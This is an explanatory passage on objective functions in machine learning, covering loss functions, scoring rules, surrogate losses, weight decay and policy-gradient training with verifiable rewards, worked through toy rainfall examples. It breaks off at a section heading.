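# Loss, reward and utility functions in supervised learning

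## How an objective function turns a model's outputs into one number

In supervised learning, a computer program learns from examples that each pair an input, x, with a label, y, which is the correct answer for that input. The input might be the pixels of a photograph and the label "cat", or the input might be one evening's weather readings and the label whether it rained the next day. A model is a formula that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ (theta). Training is the search for values of θ that bring the outputs close to the labels, in the hope that the outputs will also be right for inputs whose labels nobody knows yet.

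An objective function is a rule that converts a model's outputs into a number, which training then pushes up or down. Someone has to supply this rule because "close to the correct answer" is too vague for a computer to act on. An objective function that scores how bad one output is, given the correct label, is called a loss function and written L. A lower loss is better.

### From one output to a change in the parameters

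A toy model forecasts tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres by multiplying the depth of this evening's cloud in kilometres, x, by a single parameter, θ. The loss is the squared difference between the actual rainfall, y, and the forecast, (y − θx)², which is one common choice among many. In the two days of records, 2 km of cloud on Monday brought 3 mm of rain, and 1 km on Tuesday brought 2 mm.

Start at θ = 1. The forecasts are 2 mm and 1 mm, each of them 1 mm short, so each day's loss is 1 and the average loss is 1. To improve θ, training needs the slope of that average, meaning how fast it rises or falls as θ changes. Calculus gives a slope of −4 for Monday's loss and −2 for Tuesday's, hence −3 for the average. A negative slope means that a larger θ would lower the average. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves θ against the slope:

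new θ = old θ − λ × (slope of the average loss)

The learning rate, λ, sets the size of the step. With λ = 0.1, θ goes from 1 to 1.3, the forecasts become 2.6 mm and 1.3 mm, and the average loss falls to 0.325. Each further step halves the remaining distance to θ = 1.6, where the slope is zero and the average loss is 0.10, the lowest this model can reach on these two days.

A neural network trains the same way, with one slope for each parameter; the list of slopes is called the gradient. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, gives the same update for a network that tells electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. With many examples the full average is slow to compute, so a common shortcut is to pick one example at random and step against the slope of its loss alone. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions,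 and actions* (2021) calls this the stochastic gradient method. In the toy model, a step using only Monday's loss would have moved θ to 1.4, and one using only Tuesday's would have moved it to 1.2. The single-example steps vary, but their average equals the full step.

### The training average and the expected loss

For n examples, the average that training works on is

training average = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n)

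A forecaster is needed for future days, so the quantity of interest is the expected loss, also called the risk. This is the loss averaged over the distribution that the data come from, with every possible pair of input and label weighted by its probability. No one can compute the risk, because that distribution is unknown. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, presents the average loss on the training data as perhaps the most straightforward substitute.

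For a model fixed in advance, if the examples are independent draws from the distribution, the training loss equals the expected loss on average and converges to it as n grows. But training selects θ for doing well on those examples, so their average loss tends to be lower than the model's expected loss. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them hits the bull's eye by luck and is chosen. Similarly, if 1,000 models each guess "rain" or "dry" by coin toss for ten days, the chance that at least one gets all ten days right is about 62%. That model has a training error of zero but will be wrong on half of all future days on average.

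The usual remedy is to keep some examples out of training and average the loss on those. Because the held-out examples had no part in choosing θ, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. It stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose between models. Seldin stresses that calling some data a "test set" does not keep the estimate unbiased, because comparing two methods on that data and keeping the better one makes the data part of the selection.

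Hardt and Recht write the expected loss as the average training loss plus a remainder, which they call the generalization gap. The algebra is trivial, but it separates two ways a model can fail, since either the training loss or the gap can be large. A model that outputs zero for every input has almost no gap but is still useless because it fits the training data poorly.

All of this assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which is often false in practice. Duarte and colleagues note that physicists often train a classifier on equal numbers of signal and background events, even though signal may be very rare in the real experiment. Such a model's probabilities will be wrong for the experiment until someone corrects for the difference, even if its average training loss is low.

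### Why the score has to be a single number

Training requires a way to decide which of any two settings of θ is better, and a list of scores does not always provide one. In the toy model, θ = 1.5 gives losses of 0 on Monday and 0.25 on Tuesday, while θ = 2 gives 1 and 0, so each setting is better on one day. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) gives the standard definition of dominance, under which one list of scores dominates another if it is at least as good in every place and better in at least one. Dominance is only a partial order, so it leaves many pairs, including this one, unranked.

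The average loss is 0.125 for θ = 1.5 and 0.5 for θ = 2, so θ = 1.5 is better by that measure. If Tuesday's loss is counted ten times, the totals become 2.5 and 1, and θ = 2 is better. If each setting is instead scored by its worse day, the best possible θ is about 1.67, where the two days' losses are equal, rather than the 1.6 that minimises the average. The weather records don't determine which rule to use, so whoever writes the objective has to choose.

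The same difficulty arises when a developer cares about several things, such as a model's error and its fairness between groups. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that usually no one setting of the parameters minimises every loss. The developer must instead choose among Pareto-optimal models, which *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) defines as those that can improve on one expected loss only by worsening another. This choice requires a scalarization, a function that maps the list of losses to one number, such as a weighted sum or the largest weighted loss. Some methods postpone the choice by learning a family of models, one for each way of weighting the losses. The user then picks the weights after training, and those weights again combine the losses into one number.

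### Loss, cost, error, reward, fitness and utility

Several fields arrived at objective functions separately, and each brought its own word.

| Word | Better when | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | lower | statistics, machine learning |
| Cost | lower | control engineering, robot motion planning, machine learning |
| Error | lower | machine learning, often for the share of wrong answers |
| Reward | higher | reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving scores |
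| Fitness | higher | evolutionary algorithms |
| Utility | higher | decision theory, economics |

Usage varies even within machine learning. Raschka's *What is the difference between a cost function and a loss function* treats the two terms as synonyms. An O'Reilly textbook uses "loss" for a single observation and "cost" for a quantity that is usually the average loss over the training set. Statisticians also use "loss", but they apply it to any decision, including an estimate or the result of a test, as in the University of Bath's *Statistical Decision Theory*. "Utility" has a stricter meaning in decision theory, tied to choices between gambles, and maximising a function does not by itself make it a utility in that sense.

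The choice between cost and reward is partly a matter of habit. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers have tended to minimise costs in physical units, such as time or energy, while AI researchers have preferred to maximise rewards, an idea borrowed from animal conditioning. They complain that using rewards tempts people to invent ones that "motivate" a robot towards behaviour they already have in mind. This complaint is about how people choose the numbers, so it would apply equally to a badly chosen cost.

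### Changes that leave the best choice where it was

Minimising a loss L is equivalent to maximising −L. If model A has a lower loss than model B, then −L is higher for A than for B, so the models that minimise L are the same ones that maximise −L. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses this to translate between the two fields by setting each reward equal to minus the cost, which makes the total to maximise equal to minus the total to minimise. Georgiev and colleagues prove the equivalence for any total that is linear in the costs of the separate steps, which includes plain sums, discounted sums and long-run averages.

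Multiplying the loss by a positive constant, or adding an amount that does not depend on the output, also leaves the choice of the best output unchanged. Suppose the loss L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong is 1 − L, and a reward of +1 for right and −1 for wrong is 1 − 2L. All three rank any two models identically. The added amount can differ from example to example, such as a bonus for hard days, as long as every model receives the same bonus on the same day.

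The conditions matter because a multiplier that varies between examples changes their relative weights. Multiplying Tuesday's loss by ten was enough to reverse the ranking above. A nonlinear transformation of the loss can also change which θ is best. In the toy model, taking the square root of each loss turns squared errors into absolute errors. Each day's ranking of forecasts stays the same, but the θ with the best average shifts from 1.6 to 1.5.

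Adding a constant to the reward can change which plan is best when a program acts over many steps. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that the shift is safe if all possible courses of action from a given state have the same length, but that tasks which end at a goal usually break this condition. Suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches a door. The best plan is to take the shortest path. If we add 2 to every step's reward, the robot earns +1 per step, and the best plan is never to reach the door. The total added is 2 times the number of steps, so it varies with the robot's actions.

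A change to the loss that leaves the best θ the same can still prevent training from finding it. For example, if the toy model's loss is multiplied by 10 and λ stays at 0.1, the first step moves θ from 1 to 4, the second moves it to −8, and each later step lands further from the best value, 1.6. Dividing λ by 10 corrects this.

### Four days of rain

Sign flips therefore cannot explain why two sensible objectives sometimes pick different models. The reason can be seen in a small example where two models each give a probability of rain for four days.

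| Day | Outcome | Model A | A's squared error | Model B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | rain | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | dry | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| 4 | rain | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Average | | | **0.0925** | | **0.0757** |

In the squared errors, rain is 1 and dry is 0. If any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes-or-no forecast of "rain", model A is right on all 4 days and model B on 3, because B gave rain a probability of 0.55 on the dry day. Model A therefore has the better accuracy, although model B has the better mean squared error.

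Switching between maximising and minimising doesn't change which model each objective selects. Minimising the share of wrong answers (0 for A, 0.25 for B) still selects A, and maximising the negative of the squared error (−0.0925 for A, −0.0757 for B) still selects B. The two objectives select different models because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a probability falls, so A's 0.6 on a rainy day counts as much as B's 0.99, while squared error depends on how far the probability is from the truth.

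Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, make the difference exact by considering how someone would act on the forecasts. Let a false alarm carry a loss of c and a missed rainy day a loss of 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. If the probabilities are trustworthy, the best policy is to prepare for rain whenever the forecast is above c. Accuracy corresponds to the single case c = 0.5, where both mistakes carry the same loss. The mean squared error is exactly twice the average loss over all values of c, weighted evenly (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two). For the four days, relying on A gives a lower loss when c is between 0.4 and 0.55, a narrow range that includes accuracy's threshold of 0.5. Relying on B gives a lower loss when c is between 0.6 and 0.99, and the two tie everywhere else.

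In practice, different errors often have very unequal costs. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner. The alarm should sound once the probability of fire passes about 1 in 1,500, or about 1 in 5,000 if the house is worth 10,000,000 kroner. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is therefore a nearly worthless guide for either owner.

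Accuracy is also hard to train on directly. If A's output rises from 0.6 to 0.61, its accuracy stays at 4 of 4, so the slope is zero and gradient descent has no direction to move in. Developers therefore train on a smoother loss, though many still report accuracy in their results. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the mean squared error of the probabilities.

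## What each common loss function penalises

When an outcome is uncertain, the best prediction depends on the loss function that will score it. Suppose that five similar evenings led to 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 mm of rain, and that a forecaster must name a single number, g, for the next such evening. Three common losses for a guess g and an outcome y are:

- squared loss, (y − g)²
- absolute loss, |y − g|
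- 0–1 loss, which is 0 if g = y and 1 otherwise

| Guess | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss | Average 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm (mode) | 26.2 | 3.0 | **0.6** |
| 2 mm (median) | 21.2 | **2.8** | 0.8 |
| 4 mm (mean) | **17.2** | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The bold figures are the lowest that any guess can reach. The slope of the average squared loss is twice the difference between g and the mean, so it is zero only when g equals the mean, 4. Under absolute loss, raising g slightly increases the error for every evening below g and reduces it by the same amount for every evening above g. These effects balance at the median, 2, which has two evenings on each side. Under 0–1 loss, a miss by 1 mm counts as much as a miss by 11 mm, so the best guess is the most frequent value, 1.

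Squared loss weights large errors disproportionately. With a guess of 4, the wettest evening contributes 64 of the total squared loss of 86. If a faulty gauge had recorded 112 mm instead of 12, the mean would jump to 24, but the median and the mode would not change.

A model trained with squared loss approximates the average outcome among cases with the same input x, while one trained with absolute loss approximates the median. Squared loss is still widely used. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes an image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture and learns from a "flow-matching" loss. The standard form of this loss is the squared error between the change the model predicts for a partly noisy image and the change that leads towards a real one.

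Forecasts can be misjudged when the forecaster and the person scoring them have different losses in mind. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process behind the prices and forecast the true mean each day, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared loss, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute loss, at 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97. The prices are so skewed that each day's median is only 0.455 times the mean, and a forecaster who knew as much as the statistician but reported the median would have had an absolute loss of 0.86. Gneiting advises announcing the loss beforehand or naming the quantity wanted, such as a mean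 or a median.

Other losses have different best guesses. The absolute percentage error, |y − g|/y, was the most popular measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting summarises. It favours low guesses because it gives more weight to errors on small outcomes, and its best guess for the five evenings is 1 mm. A quantile loss penalises guesses that are too low and too high at different rates. If the loss is 0.9 for each millimetre too low and 0.1 for each millimetre too high, the best guess is the 90% quantile, which here is 12 mm.

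### Log loss and maximum likelihood

A forecaster can also give a probability to every possible outcome instead of choosing one. Log loss, which machine-learning papers usually call cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

L = −log q(y)

With natural logarithms, log loss is 0 when the actual outcome was given a probability of 1, 0.69 when it was given 0.5, and 4.61 when it was given 0.01. For the five evenings, the report with the lowest average loss matches the observed frequencies, with 0.4 for 1 mm and 0.2 each for 2, 4 and 12 mm. Its average loss is 1.33, compared with 1.39 for a report that gives the four values equal probability.

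Minimising log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the statistical method of choosing the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Suppose it rains on three days out of four and a model gives rain the same probability, q, every day. If the days are independent, the likelihood is q³(1 − q), which is 0.063 at q = 0.5 and peaks at 0.105 when q = 0.75. The logarithm of the likelihood is 3 log q + log(1 − q), and the total log loss is minus that sum. Since the logarithm rises with its argument, the q with the highest likelihood also has the lowest log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call maximum likelihood the most popular way of estimating probability distributions.

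Squared loss is a special case of log loss. If the outcome y is normally distributed around the forecast g with a fixed standard deviation σ, the log loss is (y − g)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so minimising squared loss maximises the likelihood.

Developers also use log loss to pretrain language models. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. The label is the token that came next in the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this as a sequence of classification problems. If the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it gives the whole string a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the three losses add up to −log 0.09, or 2.41. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses the code of nanoGPT,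 a small open-source language model, to show that the training program computes exactly this quantity.

If the family of models is rich enough to include the true next-token probabilities, those probabilities minimise the expected log loss (*Large Language Models*, 2026). On a fixed body of training text, the minimiser is the empirical next-token distribution, which is the frequency with which each token followed a given string (*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, 2026). Most long strings occur only once, so a model that fully minimised its training loss would give their recorded continuations a probability of 1 and would be of little use on new text. The label is whatever token the writer put next, so log loss penalises a low probability on a false sentence in the training data exactly as it does on a true one.

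### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. By Waghmare and Ziegel's account, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950. The Brier score is squared loss applied to a probability: (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. For an event with true probability p, the expected score is

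p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is lowest only at q = p.

The expected Brier score of a forecast q for an event with probability p is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than p. The second comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. If the probability of rain is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Log loss is also strictly proper, because the derivative of its expected value with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which has the same sign as q − p.

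A model can lower its expected absolute loss by misreporting its probability. If the probability of rain is p and the model reports q, the expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. With p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. This happens because the median minimises expected absolute loss. If we record rain as 1 and dry as 0, the mean outcome is p, but the median is 1 whenever p is above 0.5. A model that minimised absolute loss would therefore round all its probabilities to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same warning about the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no event, the linear score is 1 minus the absolute loss.

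The 0–1 loss is proper but not strictly proper. If the probability of rain is p = 0.7 and any report q above 0.5 counts as a forecast of rain, then reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have an expected loss of 0.3. The honest report of 0.7 minimises the expected loss, but so does any other report above 0.5.

### Confident mistakes

Under both the Brier score and log loss, forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe, but the two losses penalise confident, wrong forecasts very differently. The table shows the loss on a day that stays dry.

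| Reported probability of rain | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999999 | 1.00 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so raising confidence in a wrong forecast from 99% to 100% adds almost nothing to the penalty. Log loss has no upper limit, so a single wrong forecast made with complete certainty makes a forecaster's average loss infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

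This can change which of two imperfect forecasters scores better. Suppose floods occur on 2% of days, forecaster A always reports 0.1%, and forecaster B always reports 6%. A has the better expected Brier score, 0.0200 against 0.0212, because 0.1% is closer to 2% than 6% is. B has the better expected log loss, 0.117 against 0.139, because log loss penalises A's forecast heavily whenever a flood occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so the choice of rule has to suit the application.

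The previous section described the Brier score as an even average over decision thresholds, c, from 0 to 1. Gneiting and Raftery describe log loss similarly, but with each threshold weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)). That weight is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 51 at c = 0.02, so log loss is the more natural choice when people will act on small probabilities, as they do with floods.

Waghmare and Ziegel report that, among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) propose training a small model directly on proper scoring rules so that it can route court communications to the right office, or abstain when it is unsure. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a calibration term to a language model's reward for correct answers. They used the Brier score for this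 term because it is bounded.

### Why accuracy is seldom the training loss

As the four-day rain example showed, accuracy gives gradient descent no direction to move in. Its slope is zero for almost every setting of the parameters, and undefined where an output crosses the threshold and the number of right answers jumps. Finding the best parameters another way is also hard, because minimising 0–1 loss exactly is computationally intractable for many families of models.

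Log loss has a useful slope everywhere. Take a logistic model, which computes a score z = θx and converts it into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the loss with respect to θ is a product of three factors:

- the slope of the loss with respect to q, which is (q − y)/(q(1 − q))
- the slope of q with respect to z, which is q(1 − q)
- the slope of z with respect to θ, which is x

The factors q(1 − q) cancel, leaving (q − y)x, the error in the probability times the input. For example, with θ = 0.5 and x = 2, the score is 1 and the probability of rain is 0.73. If the day stays dry, the slope is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers θ to 0.35, and the probability for the same input falls to 0.67.

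The cancellation is a practical reason to prefer log loss to the Brier score in training. The Brier score's slope for the same model is 2(q − y)q(1 − q)x, and the factor q(1 − q) is close to zero when q is near 0 or 1. If the model gives rain a probability of 0.999 and the day stays dry, the slope is about 0.002x under the Brier score and 0.999x under log loss. Training with the Brier score therefore barely corrects a model that is confidently wrong, even though its loss is close to the maximum.

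### Surrogate losses and classification error

A surrogate loss is one that developers minimise in place of the loss they care about. For classification, theorists usually write the label as +1 or −1 and let the model output a score, f, whose sign is the predicted class. The margin, m = y × f, is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. Common surrogates are functions of the margin:

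| Margin | 0–1 loss | Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | Logistic, log(1 + e^(−m)) | Exponential, e^(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 7.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Logistic loss is the log loss of the logistic model in different notation. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, penalises wrong answers and right answers with a margin below 1, but is zero for larger margins. All three surrogates are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If a model's score is linear in its parameters, gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest loss. Neural networks don't have this guarantee because their scores are not linear in their parameters.

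A low surrogate loss is useful only if it also leads to few errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every input where one class is more probable than the other, any score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. They proved that if a loss meets this condition, then whenever the expected surrogate loss of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate does too. If the loss does not meet the condition, there are distributions for which this fails.

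A convex loss meets the condition exactly when it has a single slope at a margin of zero and that slope is negative. Hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet it. Bartlett and colleagues also give a convex loss that does not, equal to e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above. It is always decreasing, but it has a kink at zero. If the positive class has a probability of 0.4, the score with the lowest expected loss is exactly 0, which favours neither class, although the correct prediction is the negative class.

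They also bounded a model's excess error, which is the gap between its error rate and the lowest possible one. The bound depends on the excess surrogate loss, which is the same gap measured in surrogate loss. With hinge loss, the excess error is never larger than the excess surrogate loss, so a model within 0.01 of the best hinge loss is within 0.01 of the best error rate. With exponential loss, a model within 0.01 of the best loss is guaranteed only an excess error below about 0.14. The bounds improve when few inputs have class probabilities close to one half.

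Hinge loss has a tighter bound but discards probabilities. The score that minimises expected hinge loss is +1 whether the probability p of the positive class is 0.7 or 0.99. Under logistic loss, the best score is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 for p = 0.7 and 4.60 for p = 0.99, so a developer can recover p from it.

The theorems concern two classes and define excess loss relative to the best of all possible functions, whose loss a restricted model may be unable to approach. Suppose three-quarters of cases have x = 1 and the label +1, the rest have x = 10 and the label −1, and the model's score is θx. Any positive θ misclassifies a quarter of the cases. Hinge loss is lowest at θ = −0.1, which misclassifies three-quarters of them, because the large x greatly increases the loss from errors on the rarer cases. The bound still holds, since the excess error is 0.75 and the excess hinge loss is 0.825,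 but it is too loose to be useful. Calibration of the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that minimising it will pick the most accurate model available.

### Penalties on the parameters

Many training objectives include a term that depends only on the parameters, not on the model's outputs. The classic example adds (κ/2) × θ² to the average loss, where κ (kappa) sets the strength of the penalty. If there are many parameters, the sum of their squares replaces θ². In the toy rainfall model of the previous section, the slope of the average loss is 5θ − 8, which is zero at θ = 1.6. A penalty with κ = 1 changes the slope of the objective to 6θ − 8 and moves the best θ to 1.33, which raises the average loss on the two recorded days from 0.10 to 0.28. Developers accept this worse fit in the hope of a smaller gap between training loss and expected loss, since very large parameters often mean that a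 model is fitting accidents of its examples. Measures that discourage such overfitting are called regularisation.

In plain gradient descent, the penalty changes each update to

new θ = (1 − λκ) × old θ − λ × (slope of the average loss)

where λ is the learning rate. Every step first shrinks θ by a fixed proportion, hence the name weight decay. Most developers of large models use more elaborate update rules, and there the penalty and the shrinking come apart. Adam, for instance, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a penalty inside the loss goes through the same division, so parameters with large gradients shrink less than others. A variant called AdamW applies the shrinking separately and evenly, with a typical strength of 0.1 for language models. As Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight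 Decay and Train Better*, points out, this is no longer equivalent to adding a squared penalty to the loss. The written loss function then leaves out part of what determines the final parameters.

The purpose of weight decay has changed too. Apte argues that overfitting is unlikely when training examples far outnumber parameters, and that weight decay now mainly keeps training stable and lowers the final loss. Other recent work fits this view. Muon is an update rule that has been gaining ground on AdamW since 2025. Without weight decay, its weight matrices drift upward, which *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) traces to growth in the size of their rows. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a short burst of decay at the start of training lowered the final loss of a 162-million-parameter model by 0.018. The same burst lowered the loss by 0.024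 when applied 20% of the way through training, but raised it by 0.006 when applied 60% of the way through. This dependence on timing would be hard to explain if decay acted only as a fixed preference for small weights.

Apte proposes fading the decay out as the learning rate falls, and reports that a model with about 932 million parameters reached the same loss on held-out text in 30% fewer steps. That comparison used identical settings for both methods, which may have suited one better than the other. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tuned each method separately, over 81 runs on much smaller models, and found that most of the gain disappeared. The small advantage that remained grew with model size.

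## How training on a reward compares with training on a loss

A label identifies the right output whether or not the model produced it, while a reward scores only the output the model tried. Suppose a question has four possible answers and a model picks the second. The label "fourth answer" shows that the pick was wrong and what the right answer was. A reward of 0 rules out the second answer but leaves the other three open. Antunes and colleagues give the example of sending a letter from a court to an office, which reveals whether that office was the right one, but not which office would have been.

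Anyone who has the label can work out the reward for any answer. But the reward for a single answer is always enough to work out the label only when there are two possible answers, because ruling out one leaves the other.

Developers use rewards anyway because they often have no right output to copy, or because many different outputs would be right. Tests can check whether a program sorts lists correctly without a reference program to compare it to. Rewards also help when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model reaches its answer through a long series of random token choices, and gradient descent can't pass a slope back through them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in this setting as a workaround for that problem.

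### Estimating the gradient from sampled outputs

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives to output y for input x. Reinforcement learning calls a model seen in this way a policy. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, which weights the reward of each possible output by its probability:

J = Σ π(y|x) R(y)

The rewards themselves don't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient. Writing ∇ for the gradient,

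∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y|x)

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because the number of possible texts is astronomically large. A rule from calculus, ∇log π = ∇π/π, turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate. Replacing ∇π with π ∇log π gives

∇J = Σ π(y|x) R(y) ∇log π(y|x)

This is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y|x) over outputs drawn from the model. A training program can therefore sample one output, score it, and update the parameters:

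new θ = old θ + λ × R(y) × ∇log π(y|x)

where λ is the learning rate. The sign is positive because a higher reward is better. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and it is the simplest of the policy gradient methods.

The term ∇log π(y|x) also appears in supervised learning, where it is the negative gradient of the log loss with y as the label. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) describe most reinforcement learning on language models as similar to supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. When the reward is 1 or 0, REINFORCE uses each rewarded output as if it were a label, and the other outputs add nothing to the gradient.

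The logistic rain model of the previous section shows how the two kinds of training differ. Suppose θ = 0.5 and x = 2, so the model gives rain a probability of 0.73, and the day stays dry. Training on a loss uses the label "dry" to compute the slope of the right answer's log-probability with respect to θ, which is −1.46, so θ should fall. Training on a reward first samples a forecast from the model, then gives it a reward of 1 if it is "dry" and 0 if it is "rain".

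| Sampled forecast | Probability | Reward | Slope estimate | Slope estimate after subtracting 0.27 from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.27 | 1 | −1.46 | −1.07 |
| Rain | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Average | | | **−0.39** | **−0.39** |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Training on the label gives a slope of −1.46 every time, while training on the reward gives that slope on about a quarter of tries and zero on the rest. The reward's average slope is therefore smaller in magnitude, and its standard deviation exceeds the magnitude of that average.

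### Baselines

The last column of the table uses a baseline, which is an amount b that the program subtracts from every reward before the update. The difference, R − b, is the advantage of the sampled output. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on which output the model sampled. The contribution of b to the average is

Σ π(y|x) b ∇log π(y|x) = b Σ ∇π(y|x) = b ∇(Σ π(y|x)) = 0

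because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

In the rain example, a baseline of 0.27, the model's average reward, cuts the standard deviation from 0.65 to 0.41. It also makes failed forecasts useful, since sampling "rain" now slightly lowers its probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a reward of 1 or 0, the baseline with the smallest average squared advantage is the success probability. This baseline does not always give the least noisy gradient. In the same example, a baseline of 0.73 would give a slope of −0.39 for either forecast, with no noise. But the success probability is easy to estimate by sampling several answers to the same question and averaging their rewards.

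### Verifiable rewards and rare successes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The program might compare the final line of a mathematical solution with the known result, or run code against tests. As *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the expected reward is then the probability of success, t.

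If a question has one correct output, supervised training with log loss maximises log t, while training on the reward maximises t. The two gradients differ by a factor of t:

∇t = t ∇log t

This is why the average slope in the rain example was 0.27 times the slope from the label. When the model has a 1% chance of giving the correct answer, the average reward gradient is 1/100 the size of the log loss gradient. As that chance approaches 100%, the two gradients become equal.

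For a single question, a developer could compensate for the factor of 100 with a larger learning rate. That would amplify the noise equally and wouldn't help when the model produces no correct answer. At t = 0.01, the chance that 16 independent samples all fail is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. If every sample earns 0 and the baseline is their average, every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change. Wen and colleagues call this gradient starvation. Supervised training avoids it because the label supplies a correct answer at every step. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the policy gradient removes the limit. Training on correct answers can't make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce them.

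With many questions, the factor of t also changes which improvements count most. Raising the success rate t from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard question adds 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 on another question adds 0.10. The same improvements increase log t by 0.69 and 0.18, so the improvement on the hard question counts more.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the two kinds of training on classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with a ResNet-50 network. One version of the network learned from the labels with log loss. Another, trained with REINFORCE, sampled a class for each photograph and received a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 if not. With ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, an untrained network would receive a reward of 1 about once in 1,000 tries. Log loss brought steady gains, while REINFORCE made no meaningful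 progress, even with a baseline and a very large number of samples per photograph.

### What common algorithms maximise
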